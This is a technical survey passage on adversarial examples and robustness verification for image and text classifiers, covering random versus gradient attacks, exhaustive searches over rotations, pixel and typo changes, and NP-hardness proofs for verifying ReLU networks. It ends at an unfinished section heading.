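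In the worst case, a program that can only evaluate the function needs exponentially many evaluations, however it chooses the points. *High Dimensional Optimization through the Lens of Machine Learning* explains this with a "resisting oracle", an imagined opponent who puts the minimum in the last cube the program checks. The proof in *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) compares a constant function with one that differs from it only inside a cube the search has not visited. As long as the difference is no steeper than L allows, the program's evaluations can't distinguish the two functions. *A Distributional View of High Dimensional Optimization* (2025) concludes that the optimal algorithm is "essentially a dumb type of grid search".

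More computing power helps little. For Lipschitz functions, *Every Call is Precious* (2025) states that the best achievable error after n evaluations shrinks no faster than n<sup>−1/d</sup>, where d is the number of input dimensions, so halving the error can take 2<sup>d</sup> times as many evaluations. *LIPO+* (Serré, Beja-Battais and colleagues, 2024) proves that a family of methods that use the Lipschitz constant to skip regions that can't contain the optimum come to behave like purely random search as d grows.

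These lower bounds depend on unusual functions, which *Every Call is Precious* describes as often nearly constant with a spike somewhere, and of limited practical relevance. The networks of Zhou and colleagues come close to this worst case, but only because of how they were trained. In one of them, with 25 inputs and an epsilon of 0.5, the planted errors were on average about 0.00026 from the nearest correctly classified point. A cube that extends that far in each direction fills about 10<sup>−82</sup> of the neighbourhood. An attacker who has the weights of an ordinary network can do much more than evaluate it, so the grid bound limits only searches that ignore the network's structure.

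Real photographs are a tiny part of all possible pixel patterns, and researchers often model them as a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. This doesn't reduce the dimension d that a defence has to deal with, because the attacker can leave the surface, as Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) point out in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*. A robust classifier has to be right at every point within epsilon of the surface, and that set has as many dimensions as the whole input space.

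### What random sampling finds

Random changes almost never cause the errors that an attack finds easily. In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used a gradient attack to find a small L2 change that made a network misclassify an image. They then tried 2,000 random changes on the same image, drawn from a ball whose radius was two, five or ten times the size of the adversarial change. The last three columns below give the share of attackable test images on which at least one of the 2,000 random changes caused an error.

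| Test images | Attackable | Twice the size | Five times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 network | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 network | 97.1% | – | – | 1.4% |

The first three rows are medians over networks that each distinguish just two classes. The ImageNet networks distinguish a thousand.

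To cross a nearby boundary, a change has to move the input in roughly the right direction, and in a space with many dimensions a random direction is nearly at right angles to any given one. In d dimensions, a random change typically moves the input towards the boundary by only about 1/√d of the change's length. For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, so a random change ten times as long as the adversarial one covers less than a fifth of the distance to the boundary. For ImageNet images, √d is about 388, and such a change covers less than 3% of the distance.

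L-infinity changes behave similarly. In the earlier example of a linear score with 3,072 values, the worst change shifts the score by about 9. A random change within the same limit typically shifts it by about 0.1, because most of the small shifts cancel out.

Sutton and colleagues prove a bound for a flat boundary. If the nearest error is at distance e, the chance that a random change from a ball of radius r causes an error is at most ½(1 − e²/r²)<sup>d/2</sup>, where d is the number of input dimensions. For CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 input dimensions, the bound is less than 10<sup>−192</sup> when r is twice e, and about one in ten million when r is ten times e.

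The measured rates are much higher than that. If the boundary were flat, 2,000 tries at ten times the size would succeed on at most about one image in 5,000, but the measured rate was two in five. Real boundaries curve, and the attack followed a single gradient direction for each image, so the nearest error may have been closer than the one it found. The formula explains why random errors are rare but doesn't predict how rare they are in a real network.

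Random noise is more likely to cause errors on samples right at the boundary. Sutton and colleagues show that if two classes touch, the chance of a random error need not vanish as the number of dimensions grows. Random tests miss adversarial examples because there is a gap between typical samples and the boundary.

They therefore distinguish two kinds of stability. A classifier is stable at a sample if no change within epsilon alters the label. It is stable with a given confidence if a random change leaves the label alone with at least that probability. In their model, the confidence for a typical sample approaches 1 as the number of inputs grows, even though a small, well-chosen change still alters the label. (Randomised smoothing does obtain certificates from random noise, but for a different classifier, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input.)

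### Estimating the share of errors

Random sampling can still put an upper bound on the fraction of a neighbourhood that the classifier gets wrong. If n random points include no errors, then with 95% confidence the fraction is less than about 3/n. Ten billion points without an error would lower the bound to 3 in ten billion, which for a CIFAR-10 image with an epsilon of 8/255 allows about 10<sup>3,770</sup> misclassified images.

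Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, estimate much smaller shares with a technique called multi-level splitting:

1. Draw 10,000 random points from the neighbourhood.
2. Keep the tenth with the lowest margins, and use the highest margin among them as a cut-off.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 10,000 again, and move each copy at random, rejecting any move that takes its margin above the cut-off.
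4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the cut-off reaches zero.

Each full round multiplies the estimated share by one tenth, so the estimate falls to one in a billion after nine rounds. The last round uses the fraction of points that are misclassified instead of one tenth.

Splitting was tested on a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact methods had already shown that 172 of 500 properties had violations. Plain random sampling found no violations for 8 of these, even with ten billion samples per property. Splitting found violations for all 172, and a typical run took three seconds instead of three minutes.

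When there are no errors, the cut-off never reaches zero and the method would run forever, so Webb and colleagues stop once the estimate falls below a threshold and report zero. In one MNIST experiment the threshold was e<sup>−250</sup>, or about 10<sup>−109</sup>. A single image can take up far less than that, as little as 10<sup>−3,780</sup> of a CIFAR-10 neighbourhood. Even a flat boundary halfway to the edge of an L2 neighbourhood leaves less than 10<sup>−192</sup> of the volume on the wrong side, so the method would report zero for a sample that a simple gradient attack could break.

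A lower threshold only requires more rounds of splitting, but splitting also needs the margin to fall gradually on the way to an error. If the margin is flat except for a narrow dip, as in the three-ReLU example, the low-margin points don't show where to search next. With one input, the dip fills an eighth of the neighbourhood, so random sampling soon hits it. If an error required ten inputs to fall in such dips at once, the error region would fill about a billionth of the neighbourhood.

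Webb and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be unsuitable against a real adversary, since the errors may fill less than the threshold or have no volume at all. They recommend it for cases where bad inputs arise by chance. The share of samples with an estimate of zero is still a useful upper bound on robust accuracy, while certificates give a lower bound.

Counting all the errors exactly is harder than finding one. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) counted them by repeatedly halving the input box until a verifier could prove each piece entirely right or wrong. With just 64 ReLUs, this took more than three hours for a network with two inputs and failed to finish in 24 hours for one with five.

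Their faster, randomised method gives an interval, with at least 99% confidence, for the share of inputs that violate a safety rule. For one network from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system with five input variables, the interval was 2.35% to 5.22%. An engineer can use an interval this wide to compare two faulty networks, but not to tell a share of 10<sup>−100</sup> from zero.

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) computes a guaranteed interval rather than a statistical one. The method assumes normally distributed input noise and divides the input space into boxes. A verifier proves some boxes entirely safe and others entirely unsafe, and the program keeps splitting whichever undecided box has the highest probability. It stops when the total probability of the undecided boxes falls below a chosen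 threshold, but an adversarial example can still lie in one of them, however small that threshold is.

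## Neighbourhoods small enough to search exhaustively

An attacker who can only rotate and shift a picture chooses three numbers (the angle and the horizontal and vertical shifts) instead of thousands. A computer can try nearly all the combinations, which also shows how many adversarial examples a heuristic attack misses. Exhaustive search also works, to a limited extent, for changes to a few pixels of an image or a few letters of a sentence.

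### Rotations and shifts

Even a small rotation moves an image far in pixel distance, so researchers define this neighbourhood by limits on the angle and the shift. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees either way and shifts of about 10% of the image size, which is three pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They tried every combination of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, or 775 per image. They also ran a 200-step gradient search over the angle and the two shifts. The table gives the accuracy of networks with standard training.

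| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random change | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of ten random changes | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid of 775 changes | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On CIFAR-10, 200 gradient steps did no better than one random try. The gradient search alone would have given an estimate of 62.7% for the network's robust accuracy, which was in fact at most 2.8%.

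Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and the shift to find out why gradient search worked poorly on these parameters. The plots had many local maxima with low loss. The MNIST plots had fewer, but they also had large flat regions, which stop a gradient search too. The angles that fool a network also tend to lie in several separate ranges. Gradient searches over pixels had worked much better in earlier studies, and Engstrom and colleagues suspect that local maxima are a bigger obstacle when there are so few parameters. That seems plausible, since a search that can move in thousands of directions has more ways to escape a poor local maximum than one that can move in only three.

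The grid isn't quite exhaustive, because an adversarial example could lie between neighbouring points, which are 2 degrees or 1.5 pixels apart. It therefore gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) used the same 775 points and checked some results with a finer grid of 7,500, which lowered accuracy only slightly. This suggests that the coarse grid missed little on those networks, but adversarial examples could still lie between the points of the finer grid.

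A proof must also cover the transformations between those tested. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) bounds the value each pixel can take over a range of rotations, shifts, scalings or shears. A verifier can then rule out errors for every transformation in the range. The method resolved up to 32% more cases than earlier methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

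If the attacker can only shift the image by whole pixels, a search can test every allowed shift. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) tests all 169 shifts of up to six pixels in each direction, with pixels that leave one edge reappearing at the opposite one. Two ordinary vision transformers, a common type of image network, lost 25% and 14% of their accuracy in the worst case, while versions redesigned to handle shifts lost 2% or less. Another design, built to be unaffected by whole-pixel shifts, kept its accuracy on this grid but lost a little when the shifts went in half-pixel steps, so a perfect result on one grid may not hold on a finer one.

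Newer gradient attacks have the same problem, even with a single parameter. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) tests a vision system against camera rolls that imitate aircraft turbulence. APGD, a refined version of PGD, did no better than random search. GeoRobust divides up the range of angles and uses a Lipschitz bound to choose where to search next, which takes little computation when there is only one parameter. It found the most failures at every limit from 2 to 30 degrees.

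### Changing a few pixels

Changing one pixel of a CIFAR-10 picture means choosing one of 1,024 positions and one of 256<sup>3</sup> colours, which gives about 17 billion variants. A computer that classified a million images a second would need almost five hours to try them all for one picture. Changing one pixel of a greyscale MNIST image gives only about 200,000 variants, so trying them all is easy. But with three pixels there are 80 million ways to choose the positions alone, and with six there are 3.2 × 10<sup>14</sup>.

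Once the positions are fixed, the possible values form a box, and a verifier can bound the margin over the whole box at once instead of trying the values one by one. The main difficulty is then the number of position sets. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, say that checking each set separately is infeasible for more than two pixels.

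They started from CoVerD, a verifier that checks larger sets of pixels, each containing many small ones. For example, four pixels contain six pairs, and the three sets {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and {1, 3, 4} cover all six. If the verifier proves that no values of pixels 1, 2 and 3 cause an error, it has ruled out errors for all three pairs in that set. If the proof fails, it splits the set into smaller ones. CoVerD uses sets of up to 200 pixels and may need about a million checks for one image.

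The box for a 200-pixel set allows all 200 pixels to change together, although the attacker can change only a few, so a proof can fail because of images the attacker could never produce. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen removed much of this excess by working out the convex hull of the L0 neighbourhood, the smallest convex shape that contains it.

Consider an attacker who can change up to t pixels of a greyscale image. The convex hull of the images the attacker can reach is the set of valid images whose pixel changes add up to at most t, where each change is measured as a fraction of the largest change possible in that direction. A linear function has the same minimum over a set as over its convex hull. Here, that minimum is the function's value at the original image minus the sum of the t largest reductions that individual pixels can produce.

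In one example, the function is 2y₁ − 3y₂ + 7y₃, each input lies between −1 and 1, and the sample is (−0.3, 0, 0.65), where the function equals 3.95. Changing y₁, y₂ and y₃ can lower it by up to 1.4, 3 and 11.55 respectively. The minimum is therefore −12 if all three can change, but −10.6 if only two can. The function is one step in a small network, and using the tighter bounds throughout raised the lower bound on the network's output from −1 to 0.05, which proved that the output stays positive.

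Ignoring the limits on valid inputs can make the bound very loose, even though in high dimensions it adds almost nothing to the hull's volume. Without those limits, one input could use up the whole allowance, and the minimum in the example would drop to 3.95 − 2 × 11.55 = −19.15.

Even the tight bound is rarely enough to prove robustness without splitting. On one MNIST network, it proved robustness for 94 of the 97 images that are robust to any one-pixel change. On a CIFAR-10 network, it proved robustness for none, although an exact verifier had found 61 robust images. When Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen added the bound to CoVerD, it ran 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast as CoVerD alone on the hardest benchmarks.

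### How FocusBranch groups the sets

*FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He et al., 2026) uses a more flexible kind of group. Each group has a focus set of pixels and a minimum number of changes that must fall inside it, while the other changes can be anywhere in the image. On MNIST, for example, the group that changes pixel 10 and any four others covers about 15.5 billion sets of five pixels, and a single positive lower bound on the margin rules them all out as attacks.

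FocusBranch works as follows:

1. Sample groups of different kinds, estimate how often the bound succeeds and how long it takes, and choose the starting groups that should lead to the fastest proof.
2. Compute a lower bound on the margin over each group, and discard the group if the bound is positive.
3. Split each remaining group, either by covering its focus set with smaller sets or by fixing one more changed pixel.
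4. When a group is down to a single set of pixels that the bound can't settle, pass it to an exact solver.

A proof for one group can also cover another. If the program has proved that changing pixels 1 and 2 along with any others is safe, it can skip the group in which pixels 1, 2 and 3 all change, without computing another bound. The program needed the exact solver for only 7.4% of the instances it verified.

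An instance combines one image, one network and one limit on the number of changed pixels. Deng and colleagues excluded instances with a known adversarial example and ran FocusBranch on the remaining 3,189, which came from 13 small networks. FocusBranch proved 2,799 of them robust.

| Pixels changed | Sets of pixels on MNIST | Instances | Proved robust | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.0 × 10<sup>7</sup> | 954 | 952 | 99.8% |
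| 4 | 1.6 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 849 | 839 | 98.8% |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 740 | 641 | 86.6% |
| 6 | 3.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 646 | 367 | 56.8% |

The shares show how often the verifier finished its proof, so they aren't robust accuracies. The other 390 instances may be robust or may have adversarial examples that nobody has found. Most runs had a limit of 30 minutes on four high-end GPUs. Only one network used CIFAR-10 images. Deng and colleagues tested it only on three-pixel changes, and FocusBranch proved four of five instances robust.

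With five pixels, FocusBranch proved 641 instances, CoVerD with the convex-hull bound proved 375, and plain CoVerD proved 100. Part of FocusBranch's lead came from processing many groups at once on the GPUs. In a test without parallel processing, mostly on five and six pixels, FocusBranch proved 432 instances and CoVerD with the hull bound proved 352. FocusBranch's better grouping helped on fully connected networks. On convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across the image, FocusBranch proved slightly fewer instances, 140 against 155.

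Deng and colleagues left the well-known library auto_LiRPA out of the comparison because it reported robustness proofs for images with known adversarial examples. They traced the error to the library's code for L0 limits, which uses a sound method but assumes that every input lies between 0 and 1, even when a network uses a different scale.

### Typos and synonyms

Text can't be changed continuously, so an attacker replaces, inserts or deletes whole words or characters. Suppose a sentence has 205 letters and each can be replaced only by the letter on one particular neighbouring key. There are 205 variants with one typo, 20,910 with two and 1,414,910 with three. With the original, that makes 1,436,026 sentences, the most that Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) had to check for any sentence in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, where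 they allowed up to three typos. Allowing a fourth would raise the total to about 73 million.

They compared this full enumeration with HotFlip, a heuristic attack that uses gradients to choose substitutions. The classifiers were small networks that label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy with up to three typos.

| Training | No attack | HotFlip | Every variant |
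|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| On random typos | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% |
| On HotFlip's attacks | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| On bounds over all variants | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

Enumeration reduced the network's accuracy to 25.8%, although training on HotFlip's attacks had seemed to make it almost immune. The network had mostly learned to resist HotFlip rather than typos in general. HotFlip could miss even very simple errors, such as changing "seen" to "sern", which turned one sentence's label from negative to positive. The sentence has 26 letters, so a program could have found this error by trying 26 single typos.

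The gap was much smaller for synonyms. When up to three words could change, no sentence had more than 5,136 variants, and the network trained on HotFlip's attacks had an accuracy of 76.8% under HotFlip and 74.6% under enumeration.

The last row of the table comes from a method that covers all the variants together. The network represents each sentence as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point. Huang and colleagues stretch the points for all sentences with one substitution away from the original by a factor of three. The convex hull of the stretched points and the original contains every sentence with up to three substitutions. The program then computes a range for each unit, layer by layer, until it has bounds on the class scores. Allowing more substitutions requires a larger stretch factor but the same number of points.

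These bounds are too loose for most networks unless the networks are trained to keep them tight. In the film-review test, that training lowered ordinary accuracy by nearly six points but raised the accuracy over every variant from 10.3% to 73.1%. Huang and colleagues tested only shallow networks and expected the bounds to get looser with depth.

The neighbourhood is much larger when any single-character edit is allowed. A 200-character text with an alphabet of 60 symbols has roughly 24,000 possible replacements, insertions and deletions. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, count up to 85,686 variants for one article in the AG-News dataset, while Huang and colleagues had at most 722 when the edit was limited to one typo on a neighbouring key.

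Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared Charmer, a heuristic attack from their earlier work, with full enumeration, which was still possible for one edit. They used four datasets and three versions of the classifier for each. Accuracy under Charmer was always within 0.17 percentage points of the exact robust accuracy. On one AG-News classifier, for example, it was 62.20% under Charmer and 62.07% under enumeration. HotFlip's failures therefore don't mean that every heuristic attack on text is weak, though one edit is the easiest case.

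Enumeration ran out of time when two edits were allowed. Charmer reduced the same classifier's accuracy to 46.47%, but the worst case may be lower. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also give a Lipschitz bound on how much one edit can change the margin. If a sentence's margin is more than twice that bound, no two edits can cause an error. This check takes about a hundredth of a second per sentence and certifies 13.93% of sentences, so the robust accuracy is between 13.93% and 46.47%.

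Limiting the Lipschitz constant during training to obtain the certificates reduced ordinary accuracy from 87.2% to 66.6% on film-review sentences from the same collection that Huang and colleagues used. The method also covers only convolutional classifiers, not transformers, the networks behind current language models.

### Why the number of variants isn't decisive

Each extra free parameter multiplies the work of a search that tries every variant. The 775-point grid over three parameters is easy to search, but ten more parameters with five values each would make it almost ten million times as large. Text has similar growth, and the longest AG-News item has roughly 3.7 billion variants with two edits.

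Changing six pixels of a grey MNIST image allows about 9 × 10<sup>28</sup> variants. FocusBranch still finished more than half of its six-pixel proofs, because one bound covers all the values of a pixel and often billions of sets of pixel positions. A neighbourhood can therefore be easier to search than a far smaller one if its variants fall into large groups that a verifier can bound together.

The maximum size of those groups depends on the network. With six pixels, FocusBranch proved 55 of 62 instances on one MNIST network but only 4 of 47 on a network of similar size that classifies pictures of clothes. When the bounds are looser, the verifier has to split its groups further, until it is again checking sets almost one at a time.

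An ordinary L-infinity neighbourhood cannot be searched by working through a short list of positions, because all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image can change at once. An exact search therefore depends entirely on bounding the model's output over large regions.

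## The computational difficulty of finding the worst point

For ReLU networks, deciding whether an epsilon-neighbourhood contains an adversarial example is NP-hard. Many scheduling and routing problems are also NP-hard, and researchers have found no fast general solution to them despite decades of attempts.

### NP, NP-hardness and the level above

Complexity theorists call an algorithm fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. An algorithm that takes 2<sup>n</sup> steps is not fast in this sense, because each extra variable doubles the number of steps.

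NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. Whether a neighbourhood contains an adversarial example is such a problem, because the example itself is the proof. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Most researchers believe that no NP-hard problem has a fast algorithm, an assumption written P ≠ NP.

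The second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>, contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works against every reply?" One example is whether some setting of a network's weights makes it label every point in a neighbourhood correctly. Even checking a proposed setting is hard, because it means ruling out every adversarial example. Researchers believe that the hardest questions at this level would be hard even for a computer that could answer any NP question instantly.

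### Turning a logic puzzle into a network

The usual starting point for a hardness proof is 3SAT, a puzzle about variables that are each true or false. A clause joins three variables or their negations with "or", and the puzzle asks whether some assignment makes every clause true. For example, setting b and d to true solves this one:

(a or b or c) and (not a or b or not c) and (not b or c or d)

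A 3SAT formula with n variables has 2<sup>n</sup> possible assignments, and deciding whether any of them satisfies the formula is NP-complete. To prove that attacking a ReLU network is NP-hard, it is enough to turn any 3SAT formula into a classifier and a sample, so that an adversarial example exists exactly when the formula can be satisfied.

Marro and Lombardi give the network one input per variable, set every input of the sample to ½, and use an L-infinity epsilon of ½. The neighbourhood is then the box in which every input runs from 0 to 1, and each corner of the box is one assignment. The network below is a simplified version of one that Wurm (2026) uses for several proofs in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*.

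If x is the input for the variable a, one ReLU computes the value of "a" as 2·max(0, x − ½), and another computes the value of "not a" as 2·max(0, ½ − x). Both values are zero at the sample, and they are never positive together. The network adds up the three values in a clause to get s, and a further ReLU caps the result at 1 by computing s − max(0, s − 1). For the clause (not a or b or not c), this gives:

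| Inputs a, b, c | not a | b | not c | Clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 (the sample) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.2, 0.8, 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |

The full network sums the values of all m clauses. It outputs "solved" if the total is above m − ½ and "unsolved" otherwise. At the sample the total is zero, so the network outputs "unsolved", which counts as the correct label.

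If the puzzle has a solution, the total at the matching corner is m and the label flips. If it has no solution, no point flips the label, even one with values between 0 and 1. Rounding each input above ½ up to 1 and the rest down to 0 turns any point into an assignment, which makes at least one clause false. The three terms in that clause were all zero before rounding, so the clause contributed nothing to the original total. The other clauses contribute at most 1 each, so that total is at most m − 1 and the label stays the same.

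The puzzle above needs ten ReLUs. The attacker can flip the label by raising b and d to 1 and leaving the other inputs at ½. A puzzle with 100 variables and 400 clauses needs at most 600 ReLUs, but its box has about 10<sup>30</sup> corners.

### The theorem and its corrections

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) gave the first hardness proof for ReLU networks in *Reluplex*, which also presented a verifier. They considered a more general problem, whether any input in a given set leads to an output in a given set. Sälzer and Lange found two errors in the proof and repaired both in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), an expanded version of *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021).

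One error was in the part of the network meant to force each input close to 0 or 1. With a tolerance of 0.1, it computed max(0, 0.1 − x) + max(0, x − 0.9) and accepted x if the result was at most 0.1. But every value between 0 and 1 passes this test. For example, x = 0.2 gives zero. Sälzer and Lange replaced the test with one that gives zero only at 0 and 1.

The other error was in the proof that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues used the input as the proof of a "yes", but didn't show that some valid input can always be written in reasonably few digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used the on-off state of every ReLU. Once those states are fixed, the network is linear, so linear programming can quickly find a suitable input if there is one. This also gives a simple exact algorithm, which solves one linear program for each combination of states. Only the unstable ReLUs, whose state can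 change within the neighbourhood, add combinations. Ten of them give at most 1,024 linear programs, and 100 give up to about 10<sup>30</sup>.

Marro and Lombardi proved that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial example within epsilon of a given input is NP-complete under every Lp distance with p above zero, including L-infinity. They assume that inputs have a fixed number of bits, as images do. The result also holds when the attacker wants a particular wrong label.

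Sälzer and Lange proved that the problem stays NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. It also stays NP-hard if all weights and biases come from a set of just three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number.

### Choosing robust weights is harder still

Marro and Lombardi also proved that deciding whether a network has weights that make it robust on even one input is Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>-complete. If Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup> contains problems harder than any in NP, as researchers believe, this problem is strictly harder than attacking a network.

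Their proof again builds a network that evaluates a formula, but now the defender sets some of the variables as weights and the attacker sets the others as inputs. The defender wants weights for which no input makes the formula true. With 20 weights, each 0 or 1, there are about a million settings, and checking each one means solving an NP-hard attack problem.

The theorem depends on restricting which weights the defender can choose. Without a restriction, the defender could set every weight to zero, and the network would be perfectly robust but useless because it would give every input the same label. In practice, requiring the classifier to be accurate rules out such networks, but the proof uses an artificial restriction instead.

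### Approximate answers can be just as hard

Finding a point whose loss is guaranteed to be at least half the maximum, for example, is in general no easier than finding the worst point. Suppose the puzzle network subtracts m − 1 from its total and passes the result through one more ReLU. The highest output in the box is then 1 if the puzzle has a solution and 0 if it doesn't. An algorithm that guaranteed even a millionth of the maximum would have to return a positive number in the first case and zero in the second, so it would solve 3SAT. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that approximating a network's maximum within any factor is NP-hard even with one hidden layer.

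The minimum adversarial distance is also hard to approximate. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a certified lower bound on the L1 distance that is within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n of the true distance. Here n is the number of neurons, and o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as n grows. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.2, though the theorem describes growing networks and doesn't give an exact limit for any one size.

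The proof starts from set cover, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible that together contain every element of a list. Suppose the elements are 1 to 5 and the sets are {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4} and {4, 5}. The smallest cover has two sets, the first and third, because no single set contains every element. The network has one input per set, and raising an input from 0 to 1 means choosing that set. The label flips once every element is covered, so the L1 distance to the nearest error is essentially the size of the smallest cover. An adversarial example always exists, because the attacker can choose every set, so the only difficulty is finding how far away the nearest one is.

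In the construction, a single neuron computes the maximum of many values, but a ReLU network needs several ReLUs to do this. The constant in front of ln n may therefore be smaller for pure ReLU networks, although the factor still grows with the logarithm of the network's size.

Fast bounds can be much tighter on real networks than these limits suggest. On small networks, Weng and colleagues' own bounds came within a factor of two or three of the exact minimum distance.

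### Few inputs don't make the problem easy

The 3SAT network needs one input per variable, so the problem could still be easy when there are few inputs. With d inputs and one hidden layer of n ReLUs, the network has at most about n<sup>d</sup> linear regions, and an algorithm can list them all and solve a linear program on each. This takes polynomial time for any fixed d, but with ten inputs and 1,000 ReLUs the bound is already 10<sup>30</sup> regions. An algorithm that took 2<sup>d</sup> × n² steps would need only about a billion steps for the same network.

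Froese and colleagues showed that no such algorithm exists under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which assumes that 3SAT takes exponential time in the number of variables. Under this hypothesis, the exponent of the problem's size in the running time has to grow in proportion to d, so listing all the regions is close to the best possible method in the worst case.

Their proof uses a problem about graphs whose vertices each have one of k colours. The task is to choose one vertex of each colour so that an edge joins every pair. The network has one input per colour, however many vertices the graph has, and the input's value stands for the chosen vertex. If the red vertices have the values 1 and 2 and the blue ones 4 and 8, the four possible sums are 5, 9, 6 and 10. These all differ, so a group of ReLUs can recognise an edge from the sum of two inputs alone. The network scores one point for each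 input that matches a vertex and each pair that matches an edge. With three colours, the maximum is 6 if the graph contains the required triangle and at most 5 otherwise.

Depth can also make the problem hard. Froese and colleagues proved that if the number of layers can grow, deciding whether a network's output is ever positive is NP-hard even with one input variable. How easy it is to search over a few parameters, such as a rotation angle, therefore depends on the network as well as on the number of parameters.

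### Worst-case proofs and trained networks

These proofs use networks built to encode puzzles rather than networks trained for practical tasks such as image recognition. They therefore do not rule out that most trained networks are easy to attack optimally.

Marro and Lombardi acknowledge that they chose their networks without considering how likely such networks are in practice, and that average-case results are very difficult to obtain. They argue that the theorem is still relevant because real networks can learn functions as complicated as logical formulas. That seems plausible, but it doesn't show that networks trained on images learn such functions around typical samples. If a neighbourhood has no unstable ReLUs, for example, the network is linear there and the attack can be computed in one line of arithmetic.

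Soltanalian (July 2026) showed in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* that slightly changing a hard network's carefully chosen weights at random is not a general way to make it easy to verify. In his model, an opponent chooses the network, and then Gaussian noise changes every weight and bias independently. The program clips each result to between −2 and 2 and rounds it to a fine grid. The noise doesn't affect the input box or the threshold that the output must not exceed.

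Soltanalian proved that no exact verifier can run in expected polynomial time for every starting network, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm. This holds even for noise with a standard deviation of 2<sup>−11</sup> (about 0.0005) and for networks with one hidden layer, inputs between 0 and 1, and starting weights between −1 and 1.

Soltanalian's proof starts from the known result that it is NP-hard even to distinguish 3SAT puzzles with a solution from those in which every assignment breaks at least a tenth of the clauses. The ordinary 3SAT network wouldn't be enough, because a solvable puzzle and an unsolvable one may differ by a single clause, and noise on thousands of weights could hide that difference.

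His network uses four ReLUs per clause and adds ⅓ to its output for each true clause. With 6,000 clauses, the maximum output is 2,000 if the puzzle has a solution and at most 1,800 if every assignment breaks at least a tenth of the clauses. The threshold is 1,900, so the noise has to shift the output by at least 100 to change the answer. His bounds imply that the largest shift anywhere in the box is at most about 54 on average. The required shift and this bound both grow in proportion to the number of clauses, so the chance that the noise changes the answer shrinks exponentially as clauses are added.

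The networks still encode puzzles, and the noise is small compared with their weights. Soltanalian says his theorem doesn't show that typical trained networks are hard. But it does mean that the lack of finely tuned weights can't by itself explain why some networks are easy.

### When the weights are uncertain too

In September 2026 Wurm studied the case where the weights can vary as well as the input, for example because of a memory fault or imprecise hardware. The question is whether some weights within given ranges, together with some allowed input, produce a forbidden output.

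Without ReLUs, a network with fixed weights is linear, and linear programming solves the problem quickly. The problem becomes hard if the weights are unknown, because the network then multiplies unknown weights by unknown values and the constraints become polynomial equations. Wurm proved that this version is as hard as deciding whether any system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. The class of such problems, ∃ℝ, contains NP, and researchers believe it is larger.

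Narrowing the ranges doesn't remove the difficulty, because the proof works even when their width shrinks as a power of the network's size. But the proof requires some weights to appear in two places, as they do in convolutional layers. Wurm leaves open whether the problem is as hard when each connection has its own weight, or when only one weight is uncertain.

### Classifiers with a fast exact attack

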